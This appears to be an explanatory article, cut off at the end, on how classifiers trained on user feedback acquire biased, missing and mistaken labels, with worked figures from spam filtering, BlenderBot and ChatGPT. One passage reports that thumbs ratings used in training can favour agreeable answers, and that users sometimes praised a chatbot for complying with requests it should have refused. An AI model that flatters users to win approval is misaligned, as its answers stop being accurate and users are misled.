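# Feedback loops and missing labels in classifiers trained on user responses

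## How does a classifier learn from its users?

A classifier is a model that assigns items to classes, such as emails to spam or not spam, or chatbot requests to harmful or harmless. It learns to do this from labels, which are the recorded answers for past items. Experts can supply labels, but they are slow and expensive, so many services also collect labels from their users. When someone reports an email, gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs up or down, accepts a suggested line of code or disputes a block, the service can store that action as a label and train on it.

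Labels from user responses cost little to collect, and a large service gets a great many of them, but they are a biased sample. Most items never receive a label, and which ones do depends partly on what users cared enough to act on and partly on what an earlier version of the classifier let them see. Researchers in spam filtering, lending, music recommendation and, more recently, chatbots have all found that a model trained repeatedly on such data may reproduce its gaps and may widen them.

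### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers compute a score, often an estimate of the probability that an item belongs to the target class, and a rule turns that score into a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold. For example, a spam filter with a threshold of 0.9 moves an email to the spam folder if its score is at least 0.9 and delivers it otherwise.

The rule can flag a harmless item, which is a false positive, or pass a harmful one, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, so engineers usually fix the rate of one error and measure the other. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) compared filters for a large email service by allowing each to misclassify 1% of good emails and measuring the share of spam it caught.

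Where the threshold belongs depends on what the errors cost. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a worked case from Cursor, a code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit and sometimes displays the prediction as a suggestion. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected value of showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. Showing it pays exactly when p is above 25%. A heavier penalty for interrupting people would push that figure up. (Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and its model learns when to show nothing without computing a separate score. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, did compute one in 2022, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Jain can only guess that the score estimated the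 chance of acceptance.)

The base rate is the share of all items that belong to the class the classifier is meant to detect. Suppose the base rate of spam is 1% among 10,000 emails, so 100 are spam and 9,900 are good. A filter that misclassifies only 1% of the good emails will flag 99 of them. Even if it also catches all 100 spam emails, about half of the spam folder will be legitimate mail. A low base rate also means that examples of the class being detected are scarce, even before any labels go missing.

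### The cycle

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) draw the process as a block diagram in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, borrowing from the mathematics of control systems. The model computes a score from an item's features, which are measurable facts such as the words of an email or an applicant's credit history. The threshold turns the score into a decision. An outcome then occurs in the world, and after some delay the item and its outcome may join the data used to train the next version of the model.

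When a classifier learns from its users, its decisions determine which items they see. Users respond to some of these items, and the service records the responses as labels and retrains the model on them. The retrained model then makes the next round of decisions. This is a feedback loop because the model's decisions affect the data it next trains on.

In the feedback loop that Pagan and colleagues describe, a classifier's decision acts as a gate on its training data by determining which items get labels. An employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring that candidate, and a lender learns about repayment only from people who got the loan. Retraining alone does not create this loop, because if every item were labeled whatever the model decided, its decisions would not affect what it learned. Decisions can also affect who provides data at all. Speech assistants work less well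 for non-native speakers, some of those speakers stop using them, and the next model trains on even fewer of their voices.

The cycle can be quick. By Jain's account, Cursor handles over 400 million suggestion requests a day and needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next training step. The company credits the method with a model that makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. These results are linked because the acceptance rate counts only suggestions that appeared on screen, so withholding doubtful ones raises it. Users can neither accept nor reject the suggestions that are withheld.

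### Explicit and implicit responses

A user response is any action that a service treats as a label. Some responses are explicit, meaning that the user intends to pass judgement. Gmail's "Report spam" button is probably the most familiar example. Pressing it moves the email to the spam folder and sends Google a copy that it may analyse. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, Gmail identifies similar emails more efficiently as a user reports more. ChatGPT's thumbs up and thumbs down are also explicit, as are appeals, in which users ask a service to reverse a block. Appeals are useful because they concern items that the classifier flagged, which ordinary reports never do. Gmail's "Not spam" button is a simple form of appeal, which users can make only because Gmail keeps flagged mail in a folder they can open.

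Other responses are implicit, meaning that the service infers a judgement from something the user does for their own purposes. A programmer presses Tab to get the code, and Cursor records an accepted suggestion. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues track whether edits made by Composer, the same company's coding agent, persist in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message.

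A person or a model has to interpret an implicit response before it can serve as a label, and this is difficult. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in ordinary chatbot conversations: a rephrased request, a correction, a complaint that the answer was wrong, a request for missing detail, or praise. They read about a hundred conversations turn by turn, then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to find the same feedback automatically. It found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it marked contained none. Newer models may well do better, but labels produced this way still include the detector's mistakes as well as the user's.

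### What a good label requires

For an item to yield a good label, a user has to see it, the user has to respond, and the response has to reflect the truth about the item. The chance of getting a correct label is therefore a product:

P(correct label) = P(seen) × P(response, if seen) × P(response is true, if given)

The first two factors together give the item's propensity, the probability that it receives any label. Because the factors multiply, a high value in one cannot make up for a zero in another. For example, a service learns nothing from its users about messages that none of them see, even if they report with perfect judgement.

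Users can't label an item that the classifier hides from them. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which items have outcomes that can be seen, and "one-sided feedback" when only one of the classifier's two decisions ever yields a label. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) includes bank lending and spam detection among its examples. A lender gets labels only from approved applicants, and a spam filter that deletes what it flags gets them only from the messages it lets through. The paper shows that a model with one-sided feedback may never correct some of its mistakes.

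Labels are also missing because most users do not bother to respond. Attenberg and colleagues found that the number of emails a user labels roughly follows a power law, with a few users labeling a lot of emails and many labeling none. The users who do respond may not resemble the rest.

User labels can be unreliable even when nobody makes a mistake. Users of the email service that Attenberg and colleagues studied disagreed about what spam is, especially over newsletters and business mail, and spammers could open accounts to file false labels. To handle the disagreement, the researchers proposed a filter with a shared part and a personal part for each user, so that one person's liking for a certain kind of advertisement need not affect everyone's mail. In their test on 3.2 million emails, it left about 30% less spam in inboxes than a single shared filter did. This approach helps when the right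 answer differs from person to person, but it is less useful for a safety classifier, which needs one answer to whether a request is dangerous.

Feedback to a chatbot may also apply only to the user who gave it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan. The objection is sincere, but it doesn't show what the next person wants. They used a model to sort real complaints and corrections, and it classified only 47.9% as containing something that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer who checked 165 of these classifications agreed with 86% of them. Such feedback can still be useful. In the same experiments, models given the user's feedback fixed the problem considerably more often than models without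 it.

Users' responses sometimes measure something other than what the service's operators intended. Liu and colleagues noticed that some users praised a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of a ChatGPT update, and acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. These ratings record whether the user liked an answer, which is only loosely related to whether it was correct.

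These failures need different remedies. A more prominent report button will not recover a message that the filter deleted, and showing users more messages will not make their reports more accurate. The discussion below starts with which users respond and how accurately, then covers how the classifier treats silence (no response from a user who saw the item), and then the items it hides. Whether retraining makes the problem worse, and whether anyone can repair the damage, depends on which condition failed.

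### Missing at random, and not

Statisticians have a vocabulary for gaps in data, and one of its terms is badly misleading. Labels are "missing at random" when the gaps may be systematic but known features explain them fully. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *The difference between missing completely at random and missing at random*, use blood pressure as their example. Doctors record it more often for older patients, who also tend to have higher readings. Suppose that there are equal numbers of young and old patients, with true averages of 110 and 120, and that doctors record 20% of the young and 80% of the old. The recorded average comes to 118, although the true one is 115. But if the recorded patients in each age group are typical of that group, an analyst who knows everyone's age can average the groups separately and get back to 115. (If the gaps had nothing to do with age or anything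 else, the labels would be missing completely at random, and no correction would be necessary.)

An item has features x and a true answer y, and r = 1 means that its label was recorded. Labels are missing at random when P(r = 1 | x, y) equals P(r = 1 | x), so that once the features are known, the chance of recording a label doesn't depend on the answer. They are missing not at random when that chance still depends on the unseen answer after the features are taken into account.

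Song ratings are an example of the second case. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, surveyed 5,400 users of an internet radio service. About 94% said they "very often" rate songs they love, but only 37% said the same of songs they feel neutral about. The researchers then gave each user ten randomly chosen songs to rate. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than among the ratings the same users had chosen to enter. When a user had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings agreed well, so the difference came from which songs got rated and not from a change in users' standards. Some of that difference probably reflects which songs users heard rather than which they chose to rate, since they could steer their stations towards music they liked.

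A report button almost guarantees that labels will be missing not at random. Users can mark something as harmful but not as harmless, so whether a label is recorded depends heavily on what that label would be. Nobody can determine from the recorded labels alone how serious the problem is in a given service. Bhaskaran and Smeeth call missingness at random a fundamentally untestable assumption, because it concerns values that nobody observed. Marlin and colleagues addressed this by collecting some of the missing values.

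### A messaging service

A hypothetical service carries 100,000 messages a day, each to one recipient. The base rate of harmful messages is 1%, or 1,000 a day. With no filter, recipients see every message. If 5% of those who see a harmful message report it, the service receives 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 50 true reports a day, plus any mistaken or malicious reports of harmless messages.

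## How many users respond, which ones, and how accurate are they?

The 5% reporting rate in this example is hypothetical. Published rates range from about 0.1% to 31%, and much of that spread comes from whether researchers divide by users, conversations or single messages.

### Users, conversations and messages

One of the most detailed public records of user feedback comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. At its release, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) warned in *BlenderBot 3* that users might not be invested enough to give adequate feedback and that some might be hostile. Users could give any of the bot's messages a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and could pick a reason for a thumbs down, such as "inappropriate" or "off topic". Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*,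 analysed the first fifteen weeks, which included 227,637 conversations and about 2.76 million messages from the bot. BlenderBot 3 is long obsolete and its figures are historical, but Meta released the conversations and paid people to check a sample of the feedback, so we can examine the quality of the feedback as well as the quantity.

In those fifteen weeks, 31% of users gave feedback at least once, and 19% of conversations contained some. About 4.5% of the bot's messages received feedback, split almost evenly between thumbs up and thumbs down.

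All three percentages describe the same behaviour. A user who pressed a thumb button once in fifteen weeks counts as much towards the 31% as a user who rated everything. The average conversation contained 12 bot messages. If each message independently had a 4.5% chance of a reaction, about 42% of conversations of that length would contain at least one. The real figure is less than half of that, partly because conversations vary in length and partly because reactions cluster. Conversations with any feedback averaged nearly three reactions.

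For training, the share of messages is usually the most important of the three, because a classifier learns from labeled messages and 95.5% of the messages had no label. The share of users is more useful for judging whose opinions the labels represent. A company can truthfully report that almost a third of its users give feedback and still have labels for very little of its traffic.

Other services have reported lower rates. One recommender system's surveys had a response rate of about 2%, and the rate of Love reactions on Meta AI, the company's later assistant, was about 0.1%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) doesn't give a rate, but it reports roughly 60,000 messages that had both a thumb and a follow-up message from the user, in a sample of one in every 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025. It also reports that consumer use rose from 451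 million messages a day to 2.6 billion over that period. At a constant growth rate, that makes about 450 billion messages over the year, or 45 million in the sample, so the response rate would be near 0.13%. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It leaves out thumbs on the last message of a conversation, and it is too low if the researchers drew from a table that was already a sample, as they did elsewhere in the study.

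Raw counts can make users seem more responsive than they are. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, used data from a large email provider whose users filed about 1.5 million spam reports a day. The response rate can't be calculated, because the number of messages those users read without reporting is unknown. The researchers also followed 2,715 users with a good reporting history for a month, and few of them reported every day or nearly every day.

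### What one flag caught

Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample of BlenderBot's messages, and used the majority's judgment. The sample included messages with every kind of user reaction and messages with none.

| User's reaction | Bot messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
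| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |

A message that a user called off topic was far more likely to be bad than a message with no reaction. A thumbs up was much less informative, because most messages with no reaction were good anyway.

The "inappropriate" flag is the closest thing here to a label for a safety classifier. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, while users flagged 0.10% as inappropriate. It would be a mistake to conclude that users caught one in eleven, because crowdworkers thought that 45.8% of the flagged messages were good. The following is arithmetic on the published figures, and Xu and colleagues do not report the result themselves:

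- 1.1% of 2.76 million messages is about 30,400 inappropriate messages.
- 54.2% of the 2,272 flagged messages is about 1,230 that crowdworkers also judged bad.
- 1,230 out of 30,400 is roughly 4%.

So this flag caught about 4% of inappropriate messages. This estimate assumes that the crowdworkers were right and that the messages they saw were typical. It also counts every flagged message they judged bad as inappropriate, although some were probably just off topic or nonsensical, which would inflate the estimate. But the published percentage of flagged messages implies about 2,780 flags, not 2,272, which would raise the estimate to 5%. Some users may have noticed an inappropriate message but chosen a different reason for their thumbs down, or closed the window.

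So many of the flags were wrong because inappropriate messages were rare. Users flagged only about 0.04% of appropriate messages, but there were about 90 of those for every inappropriate one. At the same error rate, the hypothetical messaging service would receive about 40 false reports a day alongside its 50 true ones.

Users also missed a larger share of inappropriate messages in the conversations where such messages were more common. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as "adversarial" if BlenderBot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cutoff they admit is fairly arbitrary. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in the others. Yet users flagged almost the same share of the bot's messages in both, 0.104% and 0.099%. The same arithmetic as before, applied to these percentages, implies that users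 flagged about 2% of the inappropriate messages in adversarial conversations and about 9% in the others.

Users who goad a chatbot into saying something offensive probably flag it less often because they have no reason to complain when they succeed. Ordinary conversations contained under 40% of the inappropriate messages but supplied about 70% of the correct flags. A safety classifier trained on those flags would learn mostly from inappropriate messages that surprised well-meaning users, and much less from those that users deliberately provoked.

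### Which users respond?

People who work on chatbots often assume that users respond mainly when they are annoyed. The BlenderBot audit offers a way to check this for one service, by comparing how often good and bad messages received a reaction of any kind. Combining the numbers in the table above, users reacted to about 3.3% of the messages that crowdworkers would call good and about 6.8% of those they would call bad. On BlenderBot, then, a bad message was roughly twice as likely to receive a label. (This again assumes that the crowdworkers' samples were typical, and it uses their opinion of the message, which is not quite the same thing as the user's satisfaction.)

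In contrast, the radio listeners whom Marlin and colleagues surveyed were more likely to rate songs they loved. Selection can therefore favour either positive or negative responses, and a correction that assumes one could make the bias worse on a service where the other holds. The direction probably depends largely on the service's design. A radio listener who rates a favourite song may get more like it, whereas a BlenderBot user who gave a thumbs down could explain what was wrong and let the bot try again.

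Chatterji and colleagues found that 86% of the thumbs ChatGPT users gave were thumbs up. This could mean that satisfied users respond more often, but the share would be the same if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond and 86% of the answers were satisfactory. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how satisfied the users who didn't respond were.

The study's researchers also used a language model to read each user's next message for signs of satisfaction. By July 2025 it found more than four good interactions for every bad one, or about 80% good, which is not far from 86%. But the measure is weak. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's ratings agreed with those of human raters at 0.14, and the raters agreed with each other at only 0.20. The measure does pick up something, since after a thumbs up, the model was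 9.5 times more likely to rate the next message good than bad, while after a thumbs down, good and bad ratings were about equally common. It is still unclear from this evidence whether satisfied ChatGPT users are more likely to press a thumb.

Spam reports are lopsided for a simpler reason, which is that people read their inboxes but seldom look through their spam folders. At the provider that Zheleva and colleagues studied, users reported about 1.5 million messages a day as spam and only 30,000 as wrongly filtered, a ratio of 50 to 1. This ratio doesn't show how often the filter made each kind of error, but it does mean that labels correcting false positives were very scarce.

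*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of those users, 76% had given a thumbs up or down at some point, and just over half of that group said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are far above any rate measured from logs and shouldn't be read as response rates, because the researchers sought out people who had given feedback. They recruited through their own social media accounts, forums for ChatGPT enthusiasts and a paid survey site where they screened for past feedback. Respondents were also describing their habits from memory.

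Among the survey's respondents, daily users were more likely than occasional ones to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and people who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the age and sex breakdown of ChatGPT's users as a whole, so the researchers could not say whether people who give feedback differ from other users in either respect.

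Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked why people responded. Those who had written comments did so mainly to contribute to AI development, to comment on their own use of the tool, or to report a bug. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives, even though OpenAI had asked for feedback about harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT. Only 78 people answered the question about why they had used none of the feedback features. The most common reason, given by 35%, was that they didn't know the features existed, so their silence doesn't indicate what they thought of the answers.

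### Mistaken reports

Users who do respond may be wrong. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite error rates of 3% to 7% for people whom researchers asked to sort email into spam and good mail. The best filters of the time, trained on carefully checked labels, misclassified less than 0.5% of messages. A filter could therefore make about a tenth as many errors as the people whose labels it would have to learn from in practice. Cormack and Kołcz suspected that labels from a "report spam" button would be even less accurate if a service treated every unreported message as good, but they did not measure this.

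A set of 80,476 emails had both reference labels, which experts had checked, and labels from SpamOrHam, a project in which volunteers sorted the messages on a website. Measured against the reference labels, the volunteers called 10.5% of the good mail spam and 4.2% of the spam good. The emails came from Enron, the collapsed energy company, so the volunteers were reading strangers' mail. A real recipient would have found it easier to recognise a newsletter they had signed up for.

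These mistakes tended to fall on the same messages, because some emails mislead people in general. Cormack and Kołcz took two volunteers' labels for each message, and each set of labels was wrong about 5,500 times. If the mistakes had been independent, both labels would have been wrong on about 380 messages, but both were wrong on 1,467, nearly four times as many.

Training can average out random mistakes much more easily than shared ones. Suppose volunteers mislabel 7% of messages purely by chance. Among a thousand similar messages, about 930 labels will be right, and a filter that follows the majority will learn the correct answer. But if most people mislabel a particular type of message, such as a bank's genuine security warning, the filter will learn the wrong answer, and more labels of the same kind will only make it more confident.

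In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) tested leading spam filters, including recent winners of an annual competition, on labels flipped at random and on mistakes that people had really made. The wrong labels harmed the filters and sometimes broke them. Sculley and Cormack then modified the filters to tolerate errors, which worked well for random errors but much less well for real ones. According to Cormack and Kołcz's summary of the same experiments, the modified filters improved but came nowhere near the accuracy of filters with clean labels. Modern filters may cope better, but experiments that add random errors to clean data probably still underestimate the damage that real users' errors would do.

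Mistaken labels also make it hard to measure how accurate a classifier is. Cormack and Kołcz give the example of a filter that is wrong on 0.5% of messages, tested against labels that are wrong on 6%. If the filter and the labels are never wrong on the same message, they will disagree 6.5% of the time. If all the filter's errors fall on mislabeled messages, they will disagree 5.5% of the time. For a filter with twice as many errors, the range is 5% to 7%. The worse filter can therefore get the better test result, especially if it has learned to copy the users' mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz recommend training on the labels that users naturally produce, since a real filter has to learn from those, and testing on more accurate ones.

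### When users disagree

Some apparent mistakes are differences of opinion, like those over newsletters and business mail at the service that Attenberg and colleagues studied. In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007) call such messages "gray mail" because they could reasonably be considered either spam or good. They cite a 2003 survey in which two thirds of email users wanted unsolicited advertising from businesses they had already dealt with and one third considered it spam. People can also change their minds about a newsletter, and those who tire of one often report it as spam instead of unsubscribing. A filter that takes these reports literally learns that the newsletter is spam, even though other subscribers still want it.

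Yih and colleagues compared several ways to find gray mail automatically. The worst method for most settings was to pick messages that the spam filter scores near 50%, on the theory that people would be unsure about them too. The researchers suggest that many of these uncertain scores belong to plain spam that partly fools the filter. The most precise method used disagreement among users. The researchers took labels from volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, and grouped near-identical messages that different people had received. If between 20% and 80% of the labels in a large enough group said spam, they treated the group as gray. They then trained a detector on these groups.

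They then trained one filter on gray mail and another on everything else. At the same rate of misclassified good mail, the pair let through roughly 2% to 6% less spam than a single filter. This gain is modest and has a limit. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) points out that even an optimal filter will do poorly on gray mail if it gives everyone the same answer, because some recipients will always disagree with it.

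A service that collects reports can learn more from mixed labels on the same item than from a single label. One report on a newsletter could be a mistake, a matter of taste or the result of a reader not finding the unsubscribe link. If forty users report it and sixty move it out of the spam folder, those labels indicate that people disagree. This only works for items that many users see in nearly the same form, which rules out most chatbot conversations because they happen only once.

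### Malicious reports and reporter reputation

Spammers have a motive to file false reports, particularly to tell a filter that their own messages are good. A common defence is to give more weight to users whose past reports have proved reliable. Zheleva and colleagues describe such a system in detail. It keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every reporter and changes it as follows:

after a good report: new trust = old trust + α(1 − old trust)

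after a bad report: new trust = old trust − β(old trust)

The constants α and β control how quickly users gain and lose trust. In the main experiment, α was 0.3 and β was 0.5. A new user starting from zero would rise to 0.3 after one rewarded report and 0.51 after a second, and one bad report would then halve the score to about 0.26. A user can gain trust only once per period, such as a day, but loses it for every bad report. For each group of near-identical messages, the system adds up the trust scores of the trusted users who reported it and marks the group as spam if the total passes a threshold.

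The researchers ran the system on a month of real reports about spam that the provider's existing filter had missed. They assembled a group of 34,803 trusted users, less than 1% of all accounts. On an average day, 43.8% of the confirmed spam campaigns were reported by at least one of these users. Trusted users sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the message, compared with 83.5% for everyone else. Any real service would want reports from more than one trusted user, but requiring them reduced coverage sharply because there were too few reports.

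The researchers found no sign of cheating in that data, so they simulated attackers separately. In the simulation, 15% of accounts were malicious, but they made up half of the users reporting on any given day. When trust was slow to gain and quick to lose (α = 0.1, β = 0.9), the trusted group contained no attackers but also excluded 22% of honest users. When trust was easy to gain and slow to lose (α = 0.5, β = 0.1), every honest user got in, and attackers made up 14% of the group. A patient attacker can also earn trust by reporting other people's spam accurately. With the stricter settings and a trust threshold of 0.9, this would take at least 22 rewarded days per account, which would hinder a spammer who needs many accounts but not make the attack impractical.

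A bigger weakness is that the system rates users as reliable when they agree with the group. Users lose trust if they mark a message as good after trusted reporters have caused it to be classified as spam. If the message is a newsletter, these users include subscribers who wanted it. Someone who reports everything as spam, however, may never lose trust. Zheleva and colleagues recognise that newsletters and other bulk mail are at risk, and suggest that users put the senders they want on a personal safe list. They could not measure how much good mail the system would block, because their data included confirmed spam but no confirmed good mail.

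Cloudmark, which sells messaging security, says its service covers some 180 million people, judges a new message from its first few reports, and weights reporters by how often other recipients have agreed with them. Its description includes no error rates.

Xu and colleagues tried a simpler version on BlenderBot's feedback. They trained a model to predict whether a message would get a thumbs up or a thumbs down, then discarded all the feedback from users whose thumbs differed too often from its predictions. This risks also removing people who notice faults that the model can't detect. Filtering raised the accuracy of the final model from 80.7% to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 judgements from crowdworkers, about a quarter as many as the 94,428 thumbs from users, reached 88.8%. The test answers also came from paid annotators, which gave that model an advantage, so the gap probably overstates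 how much worse the users' judgement was. Adding the filtered thumbs to the crowdworkers' judgements raised accuracy slightly, to 89.2%, but lowered it from 90.4% to 87.6% on a separate test of telling safe messages from unsafe ones.

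## What does a classifier learn when silence is read as an answer?

BlenderBot's users left about 95% of its messages without a reaction. People who train classifiers on such data usually drop the items that got no response, count silence as a "no", or count it as agreement with the classifier.

Suppose a spam filter delivers one email and moves another to the spam folder, and the recipient looks at both but doesn't mark either one. If the service drops emails that get no response, neither enters the training data. If it counts silence as "no, this isn't spam", both enter as good mail. If it counts silence as agreement with the filter, the first enters as good mail and the second as spam. The recipient did the same thing in each case, so the labels differ only because of how the service interprets silence.

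### Dropping silence

Dropping items that received no response avoids inventing labels, but the service then measures only the quality of the items that did receive one, which may be quite different from the quality of all its items.

Let q be the share of a chatbot's answers that are good, and let users respond to good answers at a rate r1 and to bad ones at a rate r0. Assume that users are never wrong, so good answers get only approvals and bad ones get only complaints. Out of N answers, the good ones bring N·q·r1 approvals and the bad ones bring N·(1 − q)·r0 complaints. Dividing approvals by all responses cancels the N:

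naive approval rate = q·r1 / (q·r1 + (1 − q)·r0)

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 90% of them good, and users approve 1% of the good answers (r1) and complain about 5% of the bad ones (r0). That produces 90 approvals and 50 complaints, so the apparent approval rate is 90 out of 140, or 64%. If r1 is 2% and r0 is 1% instead, the same answers produce 180 approvals and 10 complaints, and the apparent rate is 95%, although 90% of the answers are good in both cases.

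Dropping silence multiplies the true odds by r1/r0, so the naive rate equals q only when r1 and r0 are equal. In the first example, r1/r0 is one fifth, so the true odds of a good answer fall from 9 to 1 to 1.8 to 1, which gives the naive rate of 64%. A pop-up that doubled both response rates would bring in twice as many labels but leave the naive rate at 64%, because the ratio would stay the same.

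The BlenderBot messages that received a reaction were not representative of all its messages. Crowdworkers judged about 82% of all its messages to be good, but only 68% of those with a reaction.

A high response rate doesn't prevent the bias. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions on eBay in 2002, when buyers and sellers could rate each other. Buyers left a comment after 68% of the sales, a far higher rate than any reported for a chatbot, and 99% of their comments were positive. Dellarocas and Wood then built a statistical model that treated silence as a kind of feedback, using how often each combination of comments and silence occurred and which side commented first. They estimated that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, while 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied.

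If satisfied buyers wrote all the positive comments and dissatisfied buyers wrote the rest, these estimates imply that about 85% of satisfied buyers commented, but only about 3% of dissatisfied buyers did. Traders who received a bad rating were more likely to give one back, which probably discouraged complaints. The 78.9% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody asked the buyers directly, but the true figure would have to be very high for the 99% to be a fair summary.

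The naive rate can still be useful for comparisons. If the chatbot improves so that 92% of its answers are good, and the response rates stay at 1% and 5%, the naive rate rises from 64% to 70%, which is the right direction even though the level is wrong. But if the answers stay the same and a redesign makes the thumbs-down button slightly harder to find, so that r0 falls from 5% to 4%, the naive rate rises to 69%. We can't tell these two cases apart from the naive rate alone.

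A classifier trained on the remaining labels has the same weakness. If r1/r0 is the same for every type of item, the classifier's scores will be off but in the right order, and moving the threshold fixes the problem. If the ratio varies, the order can be wrong too. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's recipes and 90% of its coding answers are good. If cooks are five times as likely to respond to a bad answer as to a good one, and programmers are equally likely to respond to either, the recipes will appear to be 79% good and the coding answers 90%.

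Services that offer only a report button can't drop silence from their training data, because every remaining label would be "harmful" and a classifier that flagged everything would fit the data perfectly. *Probably Approximately Precision and Recall Learning* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related problem, in which a system has to list everyone in a photo but learns only from examples of people who are there. A system that lists every person it knows for every photo is consistent with any such training set. A service with only a report button also needs examples of harmless messages, and the easiest source is the messages that nobody reported.

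### Counting silence as "no"

eBay's old ratings can also show what happens when silence counts against the seller. eBay displayed the share of positive ratings among sales that had any rating, which drops silence. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the researchers Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing the positive ratings by all of a seller's transactions instead. In the coin auctions, this would turn 99% into 67%, which is lower than the estimated 78.9% because some satisfied buyers said nothing. As an estimate of satisfaction it is therefore too low, but it can rank sellers correctly if satisfied buyers are equally likely to rate each of them.

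The same reasoning applies to report buttons, and researchers have developed it into a field called learning from positive and unlabeled examples. A positive example is one that belongs to the class the classifier is looking for, which here is harmful messages. The training data consists of some labeled positives and many unlabeled items from both classes. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call it naive and obviously false to assume that all the unlabeled items are negative, but say the assumption is common because it lets people use ordinary training methods.

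Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out when this false assumption does little harm. Suppose that users report only messages that really are harmful. For a message with features x,

P(reported | x) = P(harmful | x) × P(reported | harmful, x)

A classifier trained to separate reported messages from all the others estimates the probability that a message is reported. If users report only harmful messages, and report each one with the same probability c whatever its features, each score is c times the probability that the message is harmful.

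With c = 5%, a message that is 80% likely to be harmful gets a score of 4%, and one that is 20% likely gets 1%. A threshold of 50% would never flag anything, because no score can exceed 5%. But the messages are still in the correct order, so a service that sends the highest-scoring 1% to human reviewers would pick the same messages as it would with complete labels, if it had enough reports to learn from. A service that needs real probabilities can divide every score by c.

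This requires knowing c, the share of positives that get labeled. Elkan and Noto suggest setting aside some labeled positives and averaging the classifier's scores on them. If an item's features leave no doubt that it is positive, its score should be c, since the only uncertainty left is whether someone labeled it. In a test on artificial data where 20% of the positives were labeled, this method estimated 19.3%. The estimate is too low when the features leave doubt. If reported messages are on average only 60% likely to be harmful, judging by their features, the average score will be 60% of c, and the service will overestimate the amount of harm by two thirds.

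Elkan and Noto also tested their approach on real data, using 2,453 protein records from a specialised database as positives and 4,906 records from a general database as the unlabeled set. Earlier work had found 348 positives in the unlabeled set. A classifier with all the correct labels was 96.0% accurate. One that treated the unlabeled records as negative and then corrected its scores reached 95.0%, and a more elaborate version reached 95.7%. These are good results, but about 88% of the positives had labels. Report buttons leave a much larger share of positives unlabeled, so this experiment is weak evidence of how well the method would work on data from them.

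Mistaken reports also cause errors, because the method assumes that users never report harmless messages. The hypothetical messaging service receives 50 true reports and about 40 false ones a day. Dividing all 90 by a reporting rate of 5% would give an estimate of 1,800 harmful messages, but the true number is 1,000. If false reports were equally likely for every harmless message, the ranking would stay the same. But mistaken reports tend to cluster on particular kinds of message, such as newsletters, and these would rise in the ranking.

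Counting silence as "no" also distorts tests. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 messages, of which 900 are harmful, and recipients who see the messages report 45 of them. Judged by reports alone, the classifier was right about 4.5% of the messages it flagged, when the true figure is 90%. The share of all harmful messages that the classifier catches is easier to estimate. If users are equally likely to report any harmful message, the reported ones are a fair sample, and the service can check how many of those the classifier flagged.

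The same issue arises with chatbots when developers code silence as zero in the data used to train a reward model. This model predicts human approval, and developers use its score to train a language model.

### When some harms are reported more than others

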